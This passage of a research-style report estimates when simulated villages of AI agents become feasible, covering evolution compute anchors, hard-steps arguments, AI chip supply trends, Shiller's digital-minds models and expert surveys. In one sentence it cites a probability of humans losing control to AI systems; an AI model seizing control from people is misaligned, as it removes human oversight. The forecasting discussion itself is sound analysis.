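- The Earth's surface is closer to 300 kelvin, which reduces the number by two orders of magnitude. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, for another two or three. Erdil subtracts four or five because real systems use far more than the minimum energy, and two or three because most of the energy doesn't power evolution.
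- That leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical limit with the rate at which people convert energy into computation. One version divides the brain's FLOP/s by the power the brain uses, and the other by the power the whole body uses. They regard the results as upper bounds because they expect a person to do more computing per joule than the Earth as a whole, where much of the energy only warms the air or goes back into space.

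The choice of rate makes a huge difference, because the amount of energy is known fairly well and the answer is simply energy multiplied by rate. The table applies three rates to the Earth's whole energy budget for a billion years, 4 × 10^33 joules, using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain:

| Conversion rate | FLOP per joule | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin, with 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^17 | 10^51 |
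| Human brain, using 20 watts | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^47 |
| Whole human body, using 100 watts | 10^13 | 4 × 10^46 |

Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds are much lower, at 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the brain's rate and 2 × 10^40 with the body's, both just below Cotra's estimate. Their best guesses are lower still, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37. They say they converted the energy the Earth absorbed over the last billion years into FLOP, but doing this at the brain's rate gives about three million times their upper bound. They must have started from much less energy or applied reductions that they don't explain in their review.

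If only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy goes into evolution, as Erdil assumes, the brain's rate implies between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which gives his own answer some support. So 2 × 10^40 is not a safe upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt have their own doubts about describing evolution in FLOP, and they warn that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. If so, even a perfect account of nature's computing would not set an upper limit on what a simulation requires.

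### Two hundred years of the world's energy

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, the roboticist Alan Winfield avoids the conversion problem by leaving his estimates in units of energy. He estimates that living things have captured a total of 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules through photosynthesis. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010.

For a lower bound, Winfield included only the animals and single-celled organisms in our direct line of descent. He had to guess how many were alive at once, and chose 1,000 for early hominids and 10,000 for early mammals. He gives the result as about 8,000 exajoules, though his inputs multiply to only about 800. The estimate can rise by nearly ten orders of magnitude from that corrected figure to the upper bound, depending on how much of the rest of life is included. Our ancestors needed plants and insects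 for food, for instance, and Winfield thinks it is almost certainly impossible to work out how much of the living world was necessary.

Artificial evolution would not have to repeat all that history, so he estimated its energy separately:

energy = generations × population × energy to simulate and test one creature

Evolving a robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons might take a population of 100 evolving over 1,000 generations. A PC could do this in ten hours, using about 9 million joules. Winfield suggests that testing a creature with as many neural connections as a human would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy. At the low end of that range, the same experiment with human-sized brains would use roughly 0.1 exajoules.

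But the experiment would need larger populations, more generations and several species evolving together, and many runs would fail. In a blog post about the paper, Winfield (2014) allows for all this by multiplying by a million, a factor he calls very optimistic. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of human energy use.

Winfield wanted to discourage people who expect artificial evolution to produce advanced AI, but his estimate is much more encouraging than Cotra's. Her 10^41 FLOP would take 2 × 10^27 joules even on hardware as efficient as the brain, or nearly four million years of global energy use at the 2010 rate. Newer chips should need less energy than the PC Winfield had in mind, which would lower his estimate, but the estimate leaves out the extra time he expects more complex creatures to take to test. He also thinks more energy alone would not be enough, because researchers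 would have to learn how to build whole ecosystems of creatures that evolve together and how to keep them going long enough to make progress.

### Were we lucky?

These estimates mostly assume that a second run of evolution would also produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our own existence is weak evidence for that. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, intelligent observers will always find that it evolved on their own planet, because there are no such observers on the planets where it didn't. If intelligence is that rare, a researcher who reruns evolution once will almost certainly get only simpler animals, such as worms and insects.

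Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Everyone in that group lives where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves in such a place is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so people who accept this assumption should favour easy evolution by the same factor.

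The evolutionary estimates would therefore stand if we accepted the Self-Indication Assumption, but we would be settling a question about biology with hardly any biological evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of that world. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

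The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent along separate lines. We could have existed without any of these animals, so their intelligence suggests that evolving this much intelligence from a primitive nervous system isn't exceptionally hard. In slides on the subject, Shulman notes that luck could still have played a part, because the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's may be very unlikely, or the common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to build on.

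The timing of our evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps it took. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolving intelligence to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only from people who succeed. On average, one lock might take ten hours to open and another a million years. But among the successful attempts, all the hard locks take about the same time, a fraction of an hour, and about as much is left at the end. The Earth probably has a little over a billion habitable years left, out of about 5.5 billion. If hard evolutionary steps behave like the locks, only a handful could have fit into Earth's history so far. Hanson calculates that with seven hard steps, only 21 percent of planets like Earth that evolved intelligence would have done so as early as ours.

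Our ancestors therefore can't have needed hundreds of separate lucky events. Shulman and Bostrom infer that very probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human line split from the chimpanzees'. The timing is also evidence that intelligence doesn't evolve very easily, since otherwise it would probably have appeared much sooner.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe how Erdil tried to correct the anchor for this. He started from a model of Hanson's in which civilisations that expand through space arise on about one planet in 10^20, typically after six hard steps. Instead of simulating 10^20 planets, a researcher could simulate one planet for longer, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows roughly with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, running a single world about 2,000 times as long makes success 10^20 times as likely. Erdil concluded that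 the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor at up to 10^47 FLOP.

He also argued that it might be zero. If the hard steps were evenly spaced, the last one happened about 300 million years ago, but he thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years. An AI developer who can start from something like an ape's abilities may therefore have no hard steps left. A researcher who starts with self-copying programs still faces the older steps, although supplying neural networks from the start, as the Harvard team did, might avoid some of them.

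### Evolving the village or just running it

The table compares the estimates for evolving intelligence with the 6 × 10^26 FLOP needed to run the ready-made village at Carlsmith's central figure.

| Estimate | FLOP | Multiple of the ready-made village |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lowest best guess | 2 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lowest upper bound | 2 × 10^40 | 3 × 10^13 |
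| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Erdil's energy-based estimate | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Cotra's anchor with Erdil's largest correction for luck | 10^47 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Meandering Moose's molecular simulation | 10^60 | 2 × 10^33 |

On Cotra's estimate, evolving the villagers would take more than a hundred trillion times (about fourteen orders of magnitude) as much compute as running the ready-made village for its full twenty years. A researcher would have to do this only once, because later simulations could reuse the evolved villagers.

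## Forecasts from models of computing supply and demand

Knowing how much compute a village needs is not enough to give a date. A forecaster also has to estimate when that much computing power will exist, and how much of it anyone will spend on simulated people. The usual method is trend extrapolation, which measures how fast something has been growing and assumes that it will keep growing at that rate, or slow down in some stated way. For agents, the calculation is:

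agents running at once = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of computing used for agents ÷ FLOP/s per agent

Spending and chip prices determine the number of chips. Better chips increase the computation each chip can perform, and more efficient software reduces the computation each simulated person needs. The share of computing used for simulations is the hardest of these quantities to forecast, because it has no trend to extrapolate and depends on whether people want simulated people at all.

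### Counting the world's chips

Nobody publishes an official total for the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains how its researchers estimate one from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They count each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 these companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about 16 million of which were running.

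An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, so the running chips could perform 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is also 10^15 FLOP/s, so the chips could run 16 million brain-like agents in real time, or 16,000 villages of 1,000 agents each. This assumes that the chips do nothing else, always run at full speed and have enough memory.

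The computing capacity that suppliers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Still, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the capacity that all suppliers together had sold by the end of 2025.

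If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total computing capacity will grow at about the same rate, from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 50 million a year later and 2 billion (2 × 10^24 FLOP/s) by the end of 2030. Worn-out chips hardly affect the result, because at this pace chips less than two years old always make up more than four-fifths of the total.

Villagers have to wait for each other's answers, so it helps to run a village at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per villager, it could run 700 villages in real time, or 35 at twenty times that speed. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Few researchers could buy such a site, but they can rent part of one.

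FLOP/s may also understate how fast the capacity to run agents is growing. Epoch's newer index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold in a year for AI agents, while ordinary computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Over four years, those rates would multiply capacity by about 450 and 46, so a forecast for 2030 can differ by a factor of about ten depending on the measure.

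### How long can the trend last?

Shiller reports that computing performance per dollar has improved by about 30 percent a year. For computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending therefore has to grow about 1.9-fold a year (1.9 × 1.3 ≈ 2.5). He estimates that spending on the most advanced AI hardware was about $100 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, it would reach $2.6 trillion in 2030 and nearly $10 trillion in 2032. The highest spending in any of his scenarios is $5 trillion, roughly what the world now spends on all information technology.

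Electricity would also become a problem. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Two billion H100-equivalents would need about 2,200 gigawatts at the same efficiency. If energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the rate Shiller cites, they would need about 400 gigawatts in 2030, or 12 percent of the electricity the world now generates.

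It is reasonable to extend the current trend of growth in computing stock to about 2030, although even that requires extraordinary investment. Extending it to 2050 would multiply the 2026 stock by more than three billion, which is not believable. A forecast for 2050 therefore has to include a guess about when growth will slow, and small differences in that guess change the forecast enormously.

### Counting the customers

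Shiller's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities uses two models covering the period to 2050. One estimates how many digital minds people will want, and the other estimates how many the world's chips could run. Shiller counts minds by their outward traits, whereas Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with digital minds*, surveyed experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience.

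The demand model treats digital minds as products. Shiller considers 17 kinds in three groups:

- Companions include virtual friends, tutors, pets and robot nannies.
- Workers include personal assistants, office employees, researchers and military drones.
- "Actors" include copies of dead people, game characters and the inhabitants of simulated worlds.

For each kind, he estimates when a good enough product will reach the market, how many people might want one, how quickly they will adopt it, and what share eventually will. He also estimates how many each customer will own and what fraction of the products will have enough of the five traits to count as minds. Each estimate is a range. The model picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of minds in each year, and repeats this many times.

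Robot pets are his worked example. In half of the runs, nobody ever develops a suitable product, and in the other half, one arrives in about 2028 to 2032. In a run where one arrives and the values are near the middle of most of his ranges, 150,000 of every million pet owners are potential customers. At first, 1 percent of them, or 1,500 people, buy a robot pet. If the number of robot pet owners grows by 70 percent a year, it reaches a ceiling of 20 percent of potential customers, or 30,000 people, in about six years. At 1.2 robot pets each, they own 36,000.

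Adding up all the products gives these totals:

| Year | Median | Mean | Upper figure (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The median column is lower than it should be, because Shiller adds up the medians for the separate products. Suppose two products each have a 40 percent chance of producing a billion minds and a 60 percent chance of producing none. Each has a median of zero, so their medians add up to zero. But if the products succeed or fail independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and the median of their total is a billion.

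The upper column has the opposite fault because, as Shiller acknowledges, it assumes that every product reaches its upper figure at once. Only the means can properly be added. The true range is therefore probably narrower than the one in the table, though it could still span several orders of magnitude.

### The people inside the simulations

Simulants are the only product on Shiller's list that resembles the villagers. Shiller defines simulants as digital minds that exist primarily within simulated environments, where they pursue their own goals, form relationships with each other and develop their own cultures. People might create them for entertainment, art or research. Ordinary game characters, by contrast, exist to take part in a human player's story. Shiller describes the agents of Smallville as an early and compelling example of simulants.

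He rates simulants high for stable goals, personality, learning and intelligence, and moderate for dealing with their environment, which gives them 14 points out of 15, or a mindedness score of 0.87. He also expects them to run 24 hours a day, which is inconsistent with an earlier passage in his report that says they will probably lack continuous lives. A virtual friend has the same score but runs for only six hours a week, so when he weights minds by their activity, one simulant counts as much as 28 virtual friends.

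Shiller gives the following numbers of simulants:

| Year | Median | Mean | Upper figure (97.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 57 million | 452 million |
| 2035 | 0 | 940 million | 8.5 billion |
| 2040 | 0 | 1.9 billion | 19 billion |
| 2045 | 0 | 2.6 billion | 24 billion |
| 2050 | 0 | 3.6 billion | 31 billion |

He presents a chart of possible years for the first viable product rather than a single date. The table gives some idea of the spread. The mean for 2030 is above zero, so simulants exist by then in some runs, but at least half of the runs still have none in 2050.

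The mean number of simulants can be 3.6 billion while the median is zero because the runs that produce simulants can produce enormous numbers of them. For example, if four runs out of five had no simulants and the fifth had 18 billion, the median would be zero and the mean 3.6 billion. The number of virtual friends is limited by how many people want one and have time to talk to it, but one person could own a whole world of simulants. Simulants make up about 30 percent of the mean total for 2050 but contribute nothing to the median.

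The zero doesn't mean that Shiller expects simulated worlds to be infeasible. He calls simulants highly speculative because they don't serve an obvious need and might be controversial. A "viable product" in his model must also be suitably marketed, so a simulated village in a university laboratory might not count even if it worked.

The totals also leave out how many simulants share a world. The 57 million in 2030 could live in 57,000 villages of a thousand, or each could have one owner and a world to itself. The first village needs only one buyer, and a model of mass demand is little help in predicting when that buyer will appear.

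### From chips to minds

Shiller's supply model starts with Nvidia's announced sales of 3.5 million Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. He takes these to be about 60 percent of the world's yearly output of AI chips, which gives 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s of new capacity in 2025. He then considers five scenarios for how long performance per dollar and production will keep growing:

| Scenario | Eventual rise in performance per dollar | Eventual rise in production | Capacity in 2030 (FLOP/s) | Capacity in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
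|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | None | None | 8 × 10^22 | 10^23 |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 6 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 7 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 10^24 | 3 × 10^27 |

The scenarios for 2030 are fairly close together, but those for 2050 differ by more than four orders of magnitude. If computing capacity keeps growing at the current rate estimated by Epoch, it will reach about 2 × 10^24 FLOP/s by the end of 2030, more than in even the highly optimistic scenario. Shiller's moderate scenario for that year now looks cautious, unless growth slows soon.

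He then has to guess what share of this capacity will run digital minds. He considers shares from 0.001 to 10 percent and finds 0.001 to 0.1 percent the most plausible, because he expects many chips to sit idle and others to run AI systems that do useful work without a personality or lasting goals.

His example for 2050 begins with 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s and assumes that digital minds use 0.1 percent of it, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If one second of a mind's experience takes 10^18 FLOP, the number of minds that can run at once is:

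2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^18 = 20,000

(Shiller's text says two thousand, but his figures give 20,000.) This is only an illustration, and 10^18 FLOP/s is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. Shiller also considers much less demanding minds, such as Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. He treats processing 100 tokens as equivalent to one second of a mind's activity. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so the same computing capacity could run about 14 billion such minds.

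The next table shows how many minds the 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s could run for several estimates, including the cheap villager described earlier:

| One mind | FLOP/s per mind | Minds running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller's example | 10^18 | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 10^15 | 20 million |
| Parts of the brain most relevant to the mind | 10^14 | 200 million |
| Llama-3 405B, 100 tokens per second | 8 × 10^13 | 250 million |
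| Llama-2 7B, 100 tokens per second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 14 billion |
| Agentopia's model, one decision every 15 minutes | 1.6 × 10^11 | 125 billion |

Replacing the demanding mind in Shiller's example with the small language model increases the answer about 700,000-fold, or nearly six orders of magnitude. The hardware forecast hasn't changed at all. (For Llama-3 405B, Shiller prints 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but his formula gives the 8 × 10^13 used here.)

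The last two rows also count something different. Llama-2 7B dates from 2023, and even the slightly larger model in Luo's experiment fell well short of running advanced agents. Shiller argues that models of this size may have room to improve, and that better training and tools could supply what they lack. That is plausible, but until somebody does it, 14 billion is a forecast of how many copies of a small model could run, not of how many advanced agents could.

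### Would demand run out first?

Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds. People have limited time for artificial friends and tutors, and chip makers have met growing demand for half a century. If people wanted more minds than existing chips could run, companies would also have a reason to build more.

His comparison supports this, but it assumes each mind needs as much compute as Llama-2 7B. In his moderate scenario, 0.01 percent of the world's computing capacity in 2050 could run 2.3 billion such minds at once, compared with a median demand of 1.3 billion. If each mind instead needs as much compute as a brain, the same share could run only 3.3 million.

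However, most of the 1.3 billion would not be active at the same time. If they were all idle for as much of the time as virtual friends, about 48 million would be running at any moment, using 0.15 percent of the world's computing capacity. Society could easily spare that much, so his claim holds for the median even if each mind needs as much computing power as a brain.

Simulants are a harder test because they run continuously. This table shows how much of the world's capacity they would use in the moderate scenario:

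| Year | Mean, small language model | Mean, human brain | Upper figure, human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 9% | 73% |
| 2035 | 0.02% | 13% | 113% |
| 2040 | 0.01% | 8% | 82% |
| 2050 | 0.02% | 11% | 94% |

Even billions of simulants would use a negligible share of the world's AI chips if they ran on small language models. With brain-like minds, the mean number of simulants would use about a tenth of the chips, and the upper figure would use nearly all of them or more. Compute could well limit very large simulated populations, unless advanced agents need much less compute than a brain.

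None of this matters much for a single village. A thousand brain-like villagers living in real time need 10^18 FLOP/s, less than a seventy-thousandth of the world's capacity in 2030 even in the highly conservative scenario. The owner's main difficulty would be paying for it. Epoch notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a social scientist has to compete for them with companies that expect to make money from them. The world may have enough computing power for a village years before anyone who wants one can afford it.

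### Cannell's shortcut

These models assume that somebody can build a good enough agent, and most don't forecast when. Jacob Cannell's *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (2022) uses compute to forecast that date as well. He treats the performance of a learning system, whether an animal brain or an artificial neural network, as proportional to the total compute used to train it. A brain's training compute is the computation it performs while it learns. Cannell extrapolated the growth in AI training compute and estimated about a 75 percent chance of human-level AI by 2032.

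His forecast is about a single AI system, but a village could follow quickly. If a company trains a human-level model with 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, its chips must average about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If one agent needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, the same chips could run more than 100,000 agents once training ends, enough for over a hundred villages. The agents would all begin as copies of one model, so this calculation applies only to the ready-made village.

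The proportional model is attractive because it needs few assumptions, but that is also its weakness. GPT-6 Astra's training took nearly 100 times as much compute as Cannell's figure for 30 years of human learning, so the model, read strictly, implies that GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than a person. That is not absurd for mathematics and programming, but the simulated societies described earlier still have trouble with memory, long projects and staying in character, which are the abilities a simulated village most depends on.

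Cannell's model also leaves out how much more efficiently people learn than current AI systems, and it can't be used to predict whether a system will keep learning after training, as a villager must. Cannell's date is therefore better evidence for when models will be intelligent enough than for when they will make good villagers.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts from a trend line rely on progress continuing at about the same pace as in the last few years, and it may no longer do so. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from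 AI helping with the research.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the speed-up lasts or grows. Suppose better memory for villagers would take six more years at the old pace. At double the pace, it would take three. If the pace doubled again after the first year, it would take two, because researchers would make two years' worth of progress in the first year and four in the second. In some economic models, AI research compresses many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

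Faster research can reduce the compute needed per agent almost immediately, because developers can run better algorithms on existing chips. But factories and power stations take years to build, even if AI helps to design them. Because Shiller's scenarios leave out AI-driven improvements in hardware, he says the scenarios should be treated as lower bounds. But he thinks supply chains would stop AI from transforming everything at once, so he considers his estimates for 2030 reasonably reliable even if general human-level AI arrives in 2027.

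Faster AI progress could even make computing power scarcer for simulated societies. Shiller lists scientific research as a use that might absorb almost unlimited compute. If a thousand AI agents doing research can improve next year's models, a company has a strong reason to give them chips that could have simulated a thousand villagers. Simulating the village would become technically easier, but the chips it needs would also become more valuable for other work.

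METR's estimate is good evidence that progress has sped up at one leading company, since few outsiders have had comparable access. It is weaker evidence about progress towards simulated villages. A well-specified task has a clear test of success, such as whether a program works, but there is no comparable test of whether a simulated villager has stayed recognisably the same person through twenty years of friendships and quarrels. AI researchers could make rapid progress on well-specified tasks and still be slow to improve the consistency of simulated people.

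Outsiders also can't easily judge how long the faster pace will last, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. Companies' own accounts are not a reliable substitute. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration. It also thought the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

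## Forecasts from expert judgement

When there is no trend to extrapolate, forecasters usually ask well-informed people for probabilities. Hardly anyone has asked them about simulated societies, and the most relevant published probabilities come from one philosopher.

### Saad's probabilities

In 2023, Saad gave a probability of more than 90 percent that people will run at least thousands of large-scale social simulations within the next century, for research, entertainment or economic purposes. Each would model at least tens of thousands of minds. The estimate assumes that no near-term catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress. It is little help with dates because it covers the whole century and counts very crude minds.

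Saad is much less confident about simulations that contain conscious minds. If technological progress doesn't halt in the next century, he gives about a 60 percent probability that large-scale simulations of this kind will become feasible. If they do, he gives about 25 percent to nobody running them on a large scale, by which he means at least thousands of simulations. That 25 percent includes about 5 percent for a universal ban and 15 percent for humans losing control to AI systems that choose not to run them. The overall probability that large numbers of them run is therefore:

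0.60 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45

He also gives a 40 percent chance to people running them without believing that the minds are conscious, and a 60 percent chance to people running them intentionally. With the 25 percent for neither, these add up to 125 percent, because both can happen. A games company might run thousands of worlds without suspecting that its characters feel anything, while a research institute creates conscious minds on purpose. The chance of at least one is 75 percent, so the chance of both is 40 + 60 − 75 = 25 percent.

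| How people run conscious simulations on a large scale | If feasible | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Only unwittingly | 15% | 9% |
| Only intentionally | 35% | 21% |
| Both | 25% | 15% |
| Not at all | 25% | 15% |

The remaining 40 percent in the last column is the chance that such simulations never become feasible. Adding the first and third rows gives a 24 percent chance that people run conscious simulations on a large scale without realising it. These are one person's rough estimates, and Saad made them before nearly all the experiments with societies of language-model agents. He began his report in 2020, and wrote that the language models released while he was finishing it made him expect advanced AI sooner.

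### Sixty-seven experts on digital minds

Caviola and Saad collected a wider range of opinions in February and March 2025. Of their 67 respondents, 18 researched digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 7 were professional forecasters, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and 4 claimed no specific expertise.

The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which could be a brain simulation as well as an AI system. Respondents had to count only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, meaning that things could go about as well or as badly for them as for a person. They gave these probabilities that somebody will have created one:

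| By the year | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 2030 | 20% | 25.5% |
| 2040 | 40% | 39.8% |
| 2050 | 50% | 48.8% |
| 2100 | 65% | 62.6% |

The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that anyone will ever create one. The obstacle respondents mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening first. Their probabilities for later years therefore partly reflect how likely they thought civilisation was to survive, as well as how hard they thought digital minds would be to create.

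Estimates varied widely between groups. For 2040, the median was about 50 percent among both digital-minds researchers and AI experts, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to support a firm conclusion, but they were the group least likely to have chosen a career because they thought digital minds were important. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups and warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible.

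A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, covering 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, is somewhat reassuring on this point. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), the median estimates of the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 were 25 to 30 percent. Both groups gave a median year of 2050 for a 50 percent chance, as did Caviola and Saad's respondents.

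Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly digital minds would multiply if the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a thousand humans within one year, a million within two, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. Some respondents expected far slower growth, so the mean time to reach a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

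One argument for rapid growth is that the chips used for training could then run many copies, as with human-level AI. The responses also included a calculation that a trillion minds, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would need 10^27 FLOP/s. That is about 500 times the computing capacity the world is likely to have at the end of 2030 on the current trend. Capacity would reach that level about seven years later if growth could continue at the same rate.

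Caviola and Saad do not seem to have run a second round. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (September 2026) still relies on their 2025 figures. It also cites a newer survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, which is mainly about consciousness in infants. In that survey, 39 percent of respondents thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 6 percent thought that some current ones are. The question had no "undecided" option and specified no dates.

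### Why a conscious machine is not a village

The first digital mind could appear well before or well after the first simulated village. The village's inhabitants don't need to be conscious, and a computer system could be conscious without living among other agents or being able to plan ahead.

Caviola and Saad's respondents mostly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before digital minds. The survey defined AGI as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median estimate of the chance that digital minds will arrive first was 27.5 percent. One reason respondents gave for expecting AGI first was that most economically valuable work doesn't require subjective experience.

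Different discoveries would also change the forecasts for digital minds and simulated worlds. A convincing proof that only living tissue can be conscious would reduce the probability of digital minds to zero, but an economist could still simulate the effects of a tax. A much better memory system might make the simulated village feasible without persuading any philosophers that its inhabitants feel anything.

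Simulated worlds hardly come up in the survey. One consideration respondents raised was that people who want to upload their minds to a computer would need somewhere to live, which gives developers a reason to build simulated worlds with other digital minds in them. The survey's question about social roles concerned minds designed to converse with humans, not with each other. Caviola and Saad considered telling respondents what counts as one digital mind but couldn't find a suitable rule.

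### Questions on forecasting platforms

On forecasting platforms, anyone can estimate the answer to a question, and the site combines the estimates. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, two of the best-known platforms, seems to have a question specifically about simulated societies.

The closest forecast is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people* (2024), which is about how many digital people there will be. In January 2025, the median of its 25 forecasters was 800,000. The middle half of the forecast ran from about 3,500 to 333 million, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude. A month earlier, when the question had 22 forecasters, the median was only 67,000. A median that can rise twelvefold after a few new or revised guesses is not very reliable. The digital people also need not share a simulated world, and some might be uploaded humans rather than AI agents, although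 Metaculus forecasters give only a 4.5 percent chance that mind uploading will have happened within five years of AGI.

Far more people have forecast human-level AI. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus had a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, was September 2027.

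To count as general AI, a single system has to pass several tests. One is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a human. The judges can send it text, images and audio, and they ask deliberately difficult questions. The rules for this test are in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also have robotic abilities and score highly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and APPS, a test of programming. According to the same source, a system could pass all of these and still be too poor at acting independently to replace human workers.

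This definition is stricter than necessary because it requires a robot body, which a simulated villager doesn't need. It is also far too lenient about long-term memory, since an agent can seem human for two hours and still forget a major event, such as its own wedding, by the following year.

### What AI researchers expect

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

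Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round of the survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But the 50 percent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand why.

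The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. Its definition of AGI comes closer to what a villager would need, because it limits cost. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

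The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050, and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though people often quote the 2050 date without this adjustment. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent chance and a corresponding date of 2047.

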